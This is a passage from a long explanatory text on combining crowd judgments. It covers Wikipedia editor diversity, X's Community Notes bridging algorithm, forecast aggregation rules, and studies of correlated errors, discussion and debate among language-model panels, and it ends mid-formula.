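To measure diversity, the researchers listed all the other articles that a group's members had edited and made a table with a row for each editor and a column for each article. The diversity score is the share of empty cells. If three editors have edited ten other articles between them, with no overlap, 20 of the 30 cells are empty and the score is 0.67. If all three have edited all ten, the score is zero. The highest possible score rises with the number of editors, so the researchers also had to allow for group size.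 For a group of 49, the average size in the sample, the highest possible score is 0.98.

Other assessors read the talk pages and rated how much the editors disagreed about the content. Diversity led to better articles when the editors argued about what to write, because arguing made them use their different knowledge. But disagreement itself also did harm. The researchers conclude that a group needs people who know the subject and people who know Wikipedia's rules, since experienced administrators can keep disputes under control.

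### Editors from both sides of politics

Political diversity could easily do more harm than good. Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2017) studied it in *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds*, using about 233,000 English articles: about 21,000 on US politics, 162,000 on social issues and 50,000 on science.

The researchers inferred editors' politics from how much text each had added to articles about American conservatism and American liberalism. Scores run from −1 for the most liberal to +1 for the most conservative. Everyone starts at zero and moves far from it only after writing a substantial amount. For example, if the starting score carries as much weight as 2,000 characters split equally between the two sides, an editor who has added 200 characters, all to articles about conservatism, scores 0.09, and one who has added 20,000 scores 0.91.

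These scores are a rough guide to people's views, since a liberal may spend years editing articles about conservatives. In a survey of editors, the correlation between score and stated party was 0.35, based on only 28 Americans.

An article's *polarisation* is the variance of its editors' scores. It is 0 if all the scores are the same and 1 if half are −1 and half are +1. To measure quality, the researchers used a program trained on volunteers' ratings to sort articles into six grades, from "stub" to "featured article". Its grade matched the volunteers' 63 per cent of the time and was within one grade of theirs 91 per cent of the time. The grade depends only on the article's content, so a well-presented falsehood could still get a high grade.

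More polarised articles had higher grades in politics, social issues and science, even after the researchers allowed for length, number of edits, number of editors and the editors' experience. A one-unit rise in polarisation multiplied the odds of a higher grade by nearly 19 in politics and by about 2 in each of the other two fields.

The figure for politics is for a one-unit increase, which is the difference between a group whose members all have the same score and one divided equally between the two extremes. The variance across all editors of political articles was only 0.04. If the unit is the variance itself, as the paper implies, a rise of 0.04 would multiply the odds by about 1.12. In the same analysis, articles with more editors had lower grades than articles of similar length with the same number of edits, which fits the finding that spreading work among more people has a drawback.

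Talk pages suggest how political differences might help. The most polarised third of groups discussed a slightly narrower range of topics than the least polarised third but used a much more varied vocabulary. Polarised groups also argued at greater length, with fewer abusive comments, and appealed more often to Wikipedia's policies, especially those requiring a neutral point of view and banning original research. In the survey, one editor admitted that an intense conflict over a page related to homosexuality had improved the article. Disputes were more bitter when a lone editor challenged a like-minded group, and these disputes often ended in a ban.

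The link could also run in the opposite direction, because a good article on a prominent subject may attract committed editors from both sides. Adjusting for the article's length and number of edits removes only part of this effect. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that editors who choose to work with opponents may differ from those who don't, so groups mixed at random might do no better than groups of like-minded editors.

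The scoring method suggests another explanation. Casual editors score close to zero whatever their politics, so an article they write has low polarisation even if they disagree. High polarisation therefore partly reflects how much an article's editors have written about politics. This could explain why polarisation also predicted the quality of science articles, most of which have no liberal or conservative side. The much stronger relation in political articles supports the researchers' own explanation, but following the same articles as editors join and leave would be a better test.

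Articles with more editors also had a more balanced group, with an average score closer to zero. *Collective Intelligence and Neutral Point of View* (Greenstein and Zhu, 2012) similarly found that, in a decade of articles on US politics, those with more contributors were more neutral.

### Who edits Wikipedia

An article can have a balanced group of editors only if different kinds of people turn up, and a small minority has always done much of the work. Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, said that 2.5 per cent of registered users had made half of all edits by December 2004. Ball reports that Kittur and colleagues analysed 58 million revisions and found that administrators' share of edits rose to about 50 per cent in 2004 and then fell to 10 per cent by early 2007. But administrators are only some of the most active editors. One of the researchers later added that the top 1 to 3 per cent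 of editors still contributed a significant share, although the group's membership changed a lot from month to month.

In the 96 articles studied in 2011, 15 per cent of the average article's editors were administrators, 52 per cent were other registered users and 33 per cent were anonymous.

Wikipedia's editors are not a representative sample of its readers. *Getting wise to the wisdom of crowds* repeats a New York Times figure that men write 85 per cent of entries. Andrew Dalby noted in 2007 that about 80 per cent of the English edition's editors came from English-speaking countries. Both figures are old. Such gaps probably affect Wikipedia's coverage more than its accuracy, because people seldom write about subjects they have never heard of.

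The number of active editors has fallen since 2007 in the German edition and in others. Aaron Halfaker and colleagues argued in 2013 that the main cause was Wikipedia's failure to keep new editors. The decline is consistent with Robert and Romero's finding that large crowds did better when fewer members stayed, because turnover can bring new knowledge to an article only if new people replace those who leave.

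### A rule for raters who disagree

Wikipedia's editors have to agree on one text, or at least stop changing it. Contributors to Community Notes don't have to agree, because an algorithm combines their separate ratings. Anyone can apply to join. According to *Community Notes* (2025), a study of participation in different languages, new members can only rate notes until their ratings have helped five notes reach a verdict of helpful or not helpful, after which they can also write them.

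X originally used a form of majority rule to decide which notes to publish. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) gives the threshold as 84 per cent of raters finding a note helpful. But raters tended to favour notes by people who shared their politics, so one side could get its notes published if enough of its members rated them.

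On 28 February 2022, the company, then called Twitter, switched to a *bridging algorithm*, which favours notes that people find helpful even though they usually disagree. The algorithm tries to predict every rating from four numbers:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + (f_u × f_n)

Here μ is a baseline for all ratings, i_u is the rater's general tendency to call notes helpful, f_u is the rater's viewpoint, and f_n is how strongly the note appeals to one viewpoint over the other. The approval that these terms don't explain is i_n, the note's *helpfulness score*. A note appears publicly if this score is at least 0.40.

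The algorithm estimates all these numbers from past ratings, without labels for who is on the left or the right. It uses *matrix factorisation*, a method for finding patterns in a large table with many gaps. If two groups of raters keep disagreeing about the same notes, the algorithm gives them opposite values of f_u. These values often reflect politics, but they can reflect any lasting disagreement.

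As a simplified example, suppose raters on side A have a viewpoint of +1 and raters on side B have a viewpoint of −1. The baseline is 0.3, all raters are equally generous, and 90 of each note's 100 raters are from side A.

| | Side A finds it helpful | Side B finds it helpful | All 100 raters | Appeal to side A (f_n) | Helpfulness score (i_n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First note | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0 | 0.50 |
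| Second note | 100% | 10% | 91% | 0.45 | 0.25 |

Majority rule would publish only the second note, which nearly everyone on side B rejects, while the bridging algorithm publishes only the first. In this example, the helpfulness score depends on the average of the two sides' opinions, not on how many people from each side took part. So unlike majority rule, the algorithm corrects for one kind of self-selection.

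Agreement between opponents is useful evidence because their political biases push in opposite directions. But if both sides believe the same false claim, a note that repeats it can still get a high score.

*COMMUNITYNOTES* (2025), a dataset paper, reports that the algorithm also uses only raters who have made at least ten ratings and notes that have received at least five. It fixes a note's status after two weeks. X publishes the code and the ratings, so outsiders can check the results. *Request a Note* (2025) reran the algorithm and found that 99.7 per cent of notes received the same status as on X.

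### What changed after majority rule

Bertani and colleagues compared 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors from the months before and after the switch. The contributors' estimated viewpoints became less sharply divided into two camps, even among those active in both periods. Yet the share of negative interactions between contributors rose from 32 to 39 per cent, possibly because new members must rate notes in line with the eventual verdict before they can write their own, and pointing out a flaw in a bad note takes less effort than checking all the sources of a good one.

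It is less clear whether the notes improved. Ten independent evaluators judged 80 notes from each period. The later notes scored higher on average (28.8 against 15.5), but the difference was not statistically significant. The algorithm's estimates of helpfulness did not change significantly either. The number of contributors was growing at the time, so even the fall in polarisation may have other causes.

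### Accurate notes that few people see

Bertani and colleagues cite early evidence that Community Notes can be about as accurate as professional fact-checkers. *Community Notes* limits this claim to some subjects. Published notes are also a favourable sample, because highly divisive posts are less likely to get a note that both sides accept. Their accuracy is therefore weak evidence of how the system would perform on the hardest disputes.

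Most notes are never shown, and only about 13 per cent of posts that receive at least one note ever display one. According to *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025), the share of notes that reach helpful status has broadly declined since May 2024, and writers whose notes stay hidden may stop contributing.

One cause is a shortage of ratings. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) reports simulations in which the researchers knew which notes were helpful. When all 2,000 raters rated all 2,000 notes, the algorithm suppressed only 1.3 per cent of the helpful ones. In larger simulations with far fewer ratings per note, it consistently suppressed more than 40 per cent of them. Real volunteers choose which notes to rate and typically skip most of them.

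Notes also appear late, on average 26 hours after the post, while the half-life of reposts on X is about six hours. If reposting keeps halving at that rate, about 95 per cent of a post's reposts happen before the average note appears. Posts with a visible note get fewer reposts afterwards, so faster notes could prevent considerably more reposts.

Two recent checks found notes on few of the false posts they examined. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, found no note on 93.1 per cent of the false posts it examined about the November 2026 US midterm elections (The Straits Times, *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says*, 2026). Meta modelled its system on X's, and Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, reports that notes on Instagram covered 3 per cent of the false posts debunked by one fact-checking website.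 Both checks started from falsehoods that professionals had already identified, so they leave out any that volunteers caught and professionals missed.

X has tried to increase the supply of notes with AI. Since June 2025, it has let outside developers run bots that write notes. According to a headline listed in Indicator's *AI Community Notes tracker*, eight bots account for half of all notes. In February 2026, X added *collaborative notes*, which its language model Grok drafts and revises in response to contributors' ratings and suggestions.

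De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) analysed 19,146 versions of these notes in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*. As in the laboratory chains, later versions were generally better, though not every revision helped. The largest improvements came from suggestions that challenged a draft's main claim. But collaborative notes reached helpful status less often than notes written by people or bots alone, largely because too few people rated them. Most were on posts with no other notes, so even a low success rate can add some coverage. Writing more drafts would not fix the shortage of raters, because every note still needs approval from people who usually disagree.

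## Comparing ways to combine answers that are not independent

The rule behind Community Notes corrects for one kind of unbalanced crowd by looking for agreement between people who usually disagree. Researchers have proposed other rules for crowds whose members influence each other, share information or differ widely in skill. Some of these rules require a track record, meaning each person's answers to earlier questions whose outcomes are now known, while others use only the answers to the current question. The most useful studies apply several rules to the same answers, so differences between crowds cannot explain differences in accuracy.

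### Private answers before discussion

The *Delphi method*, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, lets people learn from each other without losing their independent answers, and it doesn't require a record of their past accuracy. Each expert answers privately, a facilitator circulates an anonymous summary, and the experts then revise their answers, often over several rounds.

The *IDEA protocol* (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a modified version of the Delphi method that adds a discussion. People first look into the question and privately give a best guess, a lower and an upper limit, and their confidence that the truth lies between the limits. They then see each other's anonymous answers and discuss their reasons, to clear up misunderstandings and bring out evidence. Nobody has to agree. Everyone then privately answers again, and the organiser averages these second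 answers.

Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, tested the method on 14 questions about the near future of the Great Barrier Reef, such as how many coral-eating starfish a survey would find on one reef. They randomly divided 76 participants into eight groups that held discussions by email, and 58 people stayed for the second round. Thirteen of the questions could be scored.

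In the first round, the median error on a logarithmic measure was 0.042 for individuals and 0.032 for group averages. After the discussion, the median error for group averages fell to 0.027. About two-thirds of the total improvement came from averaging, which requires no discussion. The groups' 80 per cent ranges typically contained the truth on nine of the 13 questions before the discussion and on ten after it.

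Discussion did correct some very large mistakes. One participant first estimated 60 starfish per two-minute search, noticed the error during the discussion and changed the figure to 0.6. The survey found 0.14. But the study had no control group that answered twice without discussion, so part of the improvement may have come from thinking again.

Neither years of experience nor self-rated expertise predicted accuracy. The average of all 58 people's answers was no more accurate than that of a typical group of five to nine.

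### A few people with good records

If a small group can do as well as a large one, an organiser may gain by choosing its members carefully. In 2014, Albert Mannes, Jack Soll and Richard Larrick proposed the *select crowd*. The organiser ranks people by accuracy on earlier questions and averages the answers of the best few, typically five. This method suits crowds whose members differ in skill but make many of the same errors.

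Let s² be the average variance of individual errors. With an error correlation of 0.2 and no shared bias, the formula for correlated errors gives the mean of five people a variance of 0.36s², compared with 0.208s² for a hundred. Five selected people therefore match the hundred if their individual error variance is 42 per cent below average. If the correlation is 0.5, it needs to be only 16 per cent below average, because adding the other 95 people reduces the variance less. This calculation assumes that the selected people's errors are no more correlated than anyone else's.

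Mannes and his co-authors tested the idea on a long-running survey of professional economists. According to Fuqua School of Business' *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*, the average forecast of the ten economists with the best records over the previous five quarters was more accurate than that of the whole panel. Adding more forecasters made the average less accurate.

When nobody has a track record, one option is to select people by their confidence. Shirasuna and Honda (2023), in *Can individual subjective confidence in training questions predict group performance in test questions?*, asked about 300 people two-choice questions about cities, then simulated groups of the people who were most confident on a few of the questions. These groups generally did well, but their accuracy sometimes fell sharply on new questions, especially when they had been selected using a single earlier question.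 Confident people also tended to give the same answers, so their errors were less likely to cancel out.

### Weighting people by what they add

When people choose their own questions, ranking them by accuracy favors those who answer only easy ones. Budescu and Chen (2014), in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, instead score each person by how much worse the crowd would have done without them.

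The accuracy score for a yes-or-no event is 100 minus 100 times the Brier score, so a perfect forecast scores 100 and a forecast of 50 per cent scores 75. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo give an event chances of 90, 60 and 30 per cent, and it happens. Their average of 60 per cent scores 84. Without Ana, the average would be 45 per cent and score 69.75, so her contribution is 14.25. Without Cleo, it would be 75 per cent and score 93.75, so her contribution is −9.75. Ben's contribution is zero, because the average is the same without him.

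The organiser averages each person's contributions over many past events, drops everyone whose average is not positive, and weights the rest in proportion to their averages. The highest weights go to people who were right when most of the crowd was wrong, so the method suits crowds with correlated errors.

Budescu and Chen compared six rules for combining volunteers' forecasts of 104 current events. The volunteers chose which events to forecast. To predict each event, Budescu and Chen calculated the weights from the other 103.

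| Rule | People included | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted by contribution | 220 | 88.3 |
| Equal weights, positive contributors only | 220 | 86.5 |
| Equal weights, at least ten forecasts each | 420 | 83.7 |
| Equal weights, everyone | 1,233 | 83.6 |
| Weighted by own past accuracy, best forecasters only | 220 | 80.1 |
| Weighted by own past accuracy | 420 | 77.4 |

Contribution weights closed 28 per cent of the gap between the equally weighted average of the 420 people and a perfect score. Most of the gain came from deciding whom to include rather than from the exact weights. Weighting people by their past accuracy did worse than weighting them equally.

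The method also worked on 90 later events, with weights that Budescu and Chen updated as each outcome became known. It beat equal weights on 71 of them, but on economic events it lowered the average score from 83.7 to 78.6.

A second study used professional forecasts for the European economy. For inflation, a simple average of the six best contributors scored 62.6, compared with 57.9 for all the forecasters. Budescu and Chen found that six was best by trying every group size on the same data, so someone who had to choose the size beforehand might gain less. For economic growth, both the weighted and the unweighted crowd did worse than giving every possible range the same probability. Weights based on past contributions are unlikely to help much if nobody in the crowd knows the answer.

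### Moving an average away from one half

When people forecast probabilities, their average is often too close to 50 per cent, even if each of them has used the available evidence correctly. Suppose two analysts estimate how likely a new lender's next borrower is to default, and at first they consider every default rate equally likely. Each examines two past loans, both of which defaulted. After *d* defaults in *n* loans, the best estimate is (*d* + 1)/(*n* + 2), so each analyst estimates 75 per cent, and their average is also 75 per cent.

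If they looked at different loans, they have seen four defaults in four loans between them, and the best estimate is 5/6, or 83 per cent. Each was cautious because two loans are not much evidence, and averaging preserves that caution even though together they have more evidence. This is a simple case of the model in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017), which explains that the average counts the forecasters' common starting point twice.

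*Extremising* corrects for this by moving the average away from one half. A common formula is

extremised odds = (odds implied by the average)^a

where a is greater than 1. This is the same form as Le's correction for prices in prediction markets. The analysts' average implies odds of 3 to 1, and an a of about 1.46 turns these into the correct 5 to 1.

The right value of a depends on how much information people share. If the two analysts had one loan in common, they have seen three between them, so the best estimate is 80 per cent and a should be about 1.26. If they examined the same two loans, 75 per cent is already the best estimate and any extremising makes the forecast worse. An organiser seldom knows the overlap, so setting the value of a usually requires a record of past crowd forecasts and outcomes, though not of each person's accuracy. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*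 warns that this choice gives whoever combines the forecasts an extra degree of freedom.

Random error also makes averages too cautious, according to *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*. Someone who should say 95 per cent can be far too low but at most five points too high, so errors pull the average, but not the median, towards the middle.

In *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2022) applied many rules for combining forecasts to data from the Good Judgment Project and measured the effects on random error, bias and information. For forecasts made a month before the outcome by people with no training in probability, the plain average reduced the expected Brier score by 0.07 by cancelling random error, but raised it by 0.02 by increasing bias and discarding information. Most of that increase disappeared when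 the researchers averaged the probabilities on a scale with no upper or lower limit and converted the result back.

Of the statistical rules that need no track record, the most accurate was one that uses the spread of the forecasts to estimate how much of the disagreement is random error. It treats the rest as a sign that people know different things, and usually makes the average more extreme. With only five forecasters, it was no more accurate than averaging on the unlimited scale, but its accuracy improved more as the crowd grew. It was less accurate than that simpler average when nearly all the forecasters belonged to the same team. Teammates had already shared what they knew, so their remaining disagreements were mostly random error, which the rule partly counted as separate knowledge.

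Extremising can also move a forecast in the wrong direction when the event is rare. Lichtendahl and colleagues use the example of Phoenix, Arizona, where it rains on about 10 per cent of days. Suppose two forecasters with separate evidence both say 30 per cent. With an a of 1.5, the formula lowers their average to 22 per cent, although both have found reasons to think rain is more likely than usual. If their evidence is independent once we know whether it rains, Bayes's theorem gives about 62 per cent. Lichtendahl and colleagues therefore define extremising as moving away from the usual rate instead of away from one half. They also show that the best combined forecast is sometimes less extreme than the average, particularly when forecasters share much of their information.

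### The surprisingly popular answer

None of these rules helps much with a factual question that most people get wrong, such as who was married to Helen of Troy, unless the organiser already knows whom to trust. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, argue that votes favour widely shared knowledge over specialised knowledge, and that asking people how confident they are does not reliably solve the problem. They instead ask everyone to answer the question and predict how others will answer, then select the answer that is more popular than predicted.

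Suppose 100 people are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. It is not, but 65 say yes because it is a large and famous city, and they expect 85 per cent of people to agree with them. The other 35 know that the capital is Harrisburg, but they expect 70 per cent to say yes because they know the mistake is common. On average, the 100 people predict that about 20 per cent will say no. Since 35 per cent say no, "no" is the surprisingly popular answer.

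The method doesn't need people's track records, but it assumes that an informed minority has a better idea of what others think. It can fail if the minority is misinformed. If 20 per cent of people believe a false rumour that the rest have never heard, the rumour will be more popular than most people predict, and the method may select it.

In *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020) note that earlier demonstrations of the method mostly used questions with known answers, such as state capitals. They tested it on future events, including 110 races in the 2018 US midterm elections. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions. The third rule multiplies each vote by the voter's stated confidence.

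| Events | People | Majority | Surprisingly popular | Confidence-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 216 American football games | All students | 53.9 | 51.4 | 55.6 |
| | Best scorers on a knowledge quiz | 59.0 | 60.2 | 59.7 |
| 110 election races | Everyone | 79.1 | 80.0 | 79.6 |
| | Self-assessed experts | 77.3 | 71.8 | 76.4 |
| | Best scorers on a knowledge quiz | 79.6 | 82.7 | 80.0 |
| 465 basketball games | Mostly online fans | 65.9 | 67.3 | 65.5 |

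The method did slightly better than the other two rules among people who did well on a knowledge quiz and among the basketball fans, who were also knowledgeable. These gains are small enough to be due to chance. In the elections, for example, the best quiz scorers got 91 races right with this method and 87.5 with a majority vote, counting each tie as half. Statistical forecasts from the website FiveThirtyEight were more accurate than any of the three rules in all three sets of events.

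Self-assessed experts on the elections were individually more accurate than the whole sample, with 68 per cent of their predictions correct compared with 61 per cent, but as a crowd they did worse under every rule. There were only 32 of them, each predicting 25 races, so a typical race had about seven of their votes. With so few people, errors had less chance to cancel and the estimate of what others would say was less reliable.

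### Bringing in a different kind of judge

The recent paper *The hybrid confirmation tree* proposes replacing one of three human voters with an AI system to try to reduce correlated errors. One person and the AI decide separately. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a second person decides.

If each person is right 70 per cent of the time, the AI is right 75 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, this rule is right 80.5 per cent of the time. A majority of three people is right 78.4 per cent of the time. The rule also needs an average of 1.4 people per decision, compared with 2.4 for a majority vote that stops once two people agree.

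On six sets of real decisions, including skin cancer diagnoses and geopolitical forecasts, the rule was 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points more accurate than three-person majorities and needed 28 to 44 per cent fewer human judgments. It was also more accurate than majorities of 15 people. In five of the six sets, people's decisions were more strongly correlated with each other than with the AI's, so a second human vote added less new information than the AI's vote.

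The rule doesn't require records of people's past accuracy, but the organiser needs cases with known answers to check the AI and to decide how high its stated probability must be to count as a yes. The AI alone was more accurate than the combination in all six sets, so the rule suits organisations that require a person to approve every decision.

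## Crowds made of language models

The hybrid confirmation tree works because an AI system and a person tend to make different mistakes. Two AI systems may make the same mistakes, which matters for the crowds that researchers and companies now build entirely from language models.

### Cheap voters with shared reading

A language model picks each word at random from a range of likely ones, so it answers the same question slightly differently each time. Hundreds of answers cost little, and researchers can control exactly what information each model receives. They can also fill a group with copies of the same model, which is impossible with people. In *Wisdom Of The (AI) Crowd*, Brenne and Meske (2026) gave three models eight estimation problems, with 960 prompts in total. Averaging repeated answers from one model, or answers from all three, reduced the average percentage error by up to 37 points.

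Models that answer separately meet the practical definition of independence, since none sees another's answer. But companies train them on much of the same text, so their errors may still be correlated. That text can also include the outcome they are asked to forecast. Douven found that the model Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 70 per cent of questions settled before its training data ended and on 44 per cent of those settled later.

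### Model forecasts from 2024 to 2026

Schoenegger and colleagues avoided that problem in 2024 by asking 12 models about 31 events that had not yet happened. According to Douven, the models' median forecast was statistically indistinguishable from that of a crowd of 925 people. With only 31 questions, the test could easily have missed a moderate difference.

Douven's own results were less favourable. He asked 15 models, without web access, about 94 Manifold questions that were settled after all the models' training data ended. The plain average had a Brier score of 0.313, worse than the 0.25 for answering 50 per cent every time. A statistical rule that learned weights from earlier questions scored 0.241. The rule gave nine of the 15 models negative weights, as in the earlier example where subtracting some of a novice's answer improved on the expert's. The largest weights tended to go to models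 whose errors differed from the rest, rather than to the most accurate ones, though 15 models are too few to confirm this.

Systems that can search for news have improved quickly. In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?* by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger still found superforecasters ahead of the best model on ForecastBench, an ongoing test on real-world questions. By July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* listed several AI systems that were statistically level with them. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, is a small crowd: several models make forecasts, and another analyses their reasoning to produce the final forecast.

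Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts all date from a single round in 2024. The company sells superforecasters' services, but the objection is fair, and the institute itself lists the forecasts' age as a caveat.

Metaculus compares people and bots more directly, by having them forecast the same questions in the same season. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The gap had been about 20 points a year earlier. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, concludes that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions.

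A team of all 274 bots finished 12 points behind the professionals, far worse than the select crowd.

### How many independent judges a panel is worth

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair had answered wrongly. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs picked the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

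An agreement rate is not a correlation, so it cannot go into the formula for the equivalent number of independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the correlation itself. Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 items in each of four tasks. In the main task, they decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average error correlation was 0.391, which gives

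9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent judges

At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones. The table shows the results for all four tasks, including Kohli's calculation of how accurate the majority would have been if the models had erred independently.

| Task | Error correlation | Nine models equal | Majority right | Best model right | Majority if independent |
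|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, first set | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Sentence pairs, second set | 0.354 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 0.328 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Choosing the better chatbot answer | 0.440 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The best model was known only afterwards, so an organiser could not have used it instead of the majority's answer. But the majority was far less accurate than nine independent judges would have been, and weighting the models by their accuracy barely helped. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation between them in the main task to 0.456, which made the panel equivalent to only 1.94 independent judges. When all nine models gave the same answer in that task, they were wrong 9 per cent of the time.

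Kohli estimates that panels of people would be equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges on the first three tasks. The estimate is rough because it uses ten labels sampled for each item rather than following the same people throughout. The majority view of 100 people also defined the right answer, so some of the models' shared "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found a similar problem even in factual tests, where models sometimes agreed on a "wrong" answer because the question was faulty.

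Choosing models from different companies does little to make their errors independent. In Kohli's main task, the three most strongly correlated pairs all came from different companies. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models accept the same false claim. If each accepts 20 per cent of false claims and their errors are independent, both accept 4 per cent. At a correlation of 0.25, the value they measured for models' written answers, both accept 8 per cent.

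They also trained simple classifiers to label claims as true or false from the models' internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but reduced shared acceptance of false claims only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another type, shared acceptance rose slightly. Individual accuracy affected shared acceptance more than model family did.

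Pairwise correlations can also understate the risk that all the models in a large panel are wrong together. A rule that picks one of the models' answers must fail when every answer is wrong, as happened on 51 of the 1,000 items in Kohli's main task. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), which covers 67 models, reports that on open-ended mathematics, code and science questions, such joint failures were at least two and a half times as common as pairwise correlations implied.

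### Discussing a jar of discs

Because debate sometimes gives people better answers than averaging does, Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas, who ran two of those human experiments, tried the same procedure on small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026). They showed the models 14 photographs of a jar holding between 38 and 589 plastic discs, with a one-euro coin beside it for scale.

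Each model first estimated the number alone, 12 times per photograph. The researchers then put the models in a simulated chatroom in groups of three, one from each company. Each model had access to its own first answer and the reasons for it, but to the others' views only through the conversation. The models exchanged messages of about seven words for up to ten rounds, and all but one of the 168 groups agreed on a number. Finally, each model read the whole conversation and answered again alone.

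The researchers measured error as the squared difference between the base-10 logarithms of the estimate and the true value. The last column converts this into the factor by which a typical estimate was too high or too low.

| Estimate | Squared error | Typical factor |
|---|---|---|
| One model before discussion | 0.230 | 3.0 |
| Average of a group's first answers | 0.195 | 2.8 |
| Group's agreed answer | 0.164 | 2.5 |
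| One model after discussion | 0.159 | 2.5 |

Averaging three models reduced the squared error by only 15 per cent, whereas averaging three independent and unbiased judges would have reduced it by two-thirds. The three models were therefore equivalent to about 1.2 such judges. Discussion reduced the remaining squared error by another 16 per cent. The agreed answers were still poor, since an error by a factor of 2.5 means estimating 80 or 500 discs when there are 200.

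In a separate condition, each model saw the other two models' first estimates and revised its own without discussion. This also made the models more accurate, but the answers they agreed on through discussion were more accurate still. Discussion gives the models more text to reason with and more chances to look at the photograph, but that probably doesn't explain the gain. Groups made of three copies of one model followed the same procedure, and their agreed answers were no better than the average of their first estimates.

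Even after discussion, the mixed groups were less accurate than their best member, Google's model, was alone. Discussion helped again when the models judged whether a conference had accepted each of 100 research papers, but this time Anthropic's model alone did better than the mixed groups. A mixed discussion can therefore help an organiser who doesn't know which model suits a task, but one who knows how the models have performed before may do better with a single model.

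The same procedure also improved forecasts of the 2026 football World Cup. The groups' agreed forecasts were more accurate than the average of the models' separate forecasts in 31 of 44 events. They were also statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from Polymarket's prices, even though the models had no news from the year before the tournament. However, 44 events are too few to rule out a modest advantage for the market. All these experiments used small models, so larger ones may benefit more or less from discussion.

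### Judging a debate

The models in the jar experiment worked together. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested an adversarial method some researchers propose for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Two copies of a strong model argued for opposite answers to a question, and a person or a weaker model decided which was right. The questions concerned little-known developments in science and technology, and the experimenters arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken belief about the topic.

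Reading a debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, a substantial improvement, but still not far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing between two answers. Hearing from a single adviser, who argued for one answer, did not help.

The results for model judges were mixed, so the paper's title is a little too strong. Without a planted belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9, a drop that could be due to chance. The models started near 85 per cent and the people near 41, so the models had less room to improve, and the comparison does not prove that people learn more from the same arguments.

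Carro and colleagues also tried panels of three to seven judges. A weighted vote raised human accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent, but no voting or discussion rule significantly improved the model panels, even when they had more members. On panels of identical models, a minority gave in more often when it was right than when it was wrong, while on mixed panels it gave in more often when it was wrong. That fits the jar experiment, where discussion helped only mixed groups.

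### Repeating the market's price

Models can also become correlated with a human crowd. Half of ForecastBench's questions come from forecasting platforms, and forecasters normally see the platform's price or crowd forecast from ten days before their own is due. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, compared 527 sets of forecasts with the prices the forecasters had seen. 442 sets were significantly less accurate than the price, and none was clearly more accurate after a correction for the number of tests. The two that came closest were Cassi's system and the superforecasters, who had also seen the price.

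ForecastBench's organisers ran their own models with and without the market price. The models scored 51.5 without it and 68.1 with it, on an index where always answering 50 per cent scores 50. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9, so nearly all the models' apparent skill on these questions came from the price, and their changes to it lowered the score on balance.

Some entries follow the market price closely. In one leading entry, 67 per cent of forecasts were within half a percentage point of a market price. But only 77 of 531 sets of forecasts had a correlation with the price above 0.95. A close match also doesn't prove copying, since half the questions had prices within five points of 0 or 100, where independent forecasters would often agree.

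If an organiser mixes a model's forecast with the market's price and gives the model a weight of w, then

error of the mixture = error of the price + w × (model's forecast − price)

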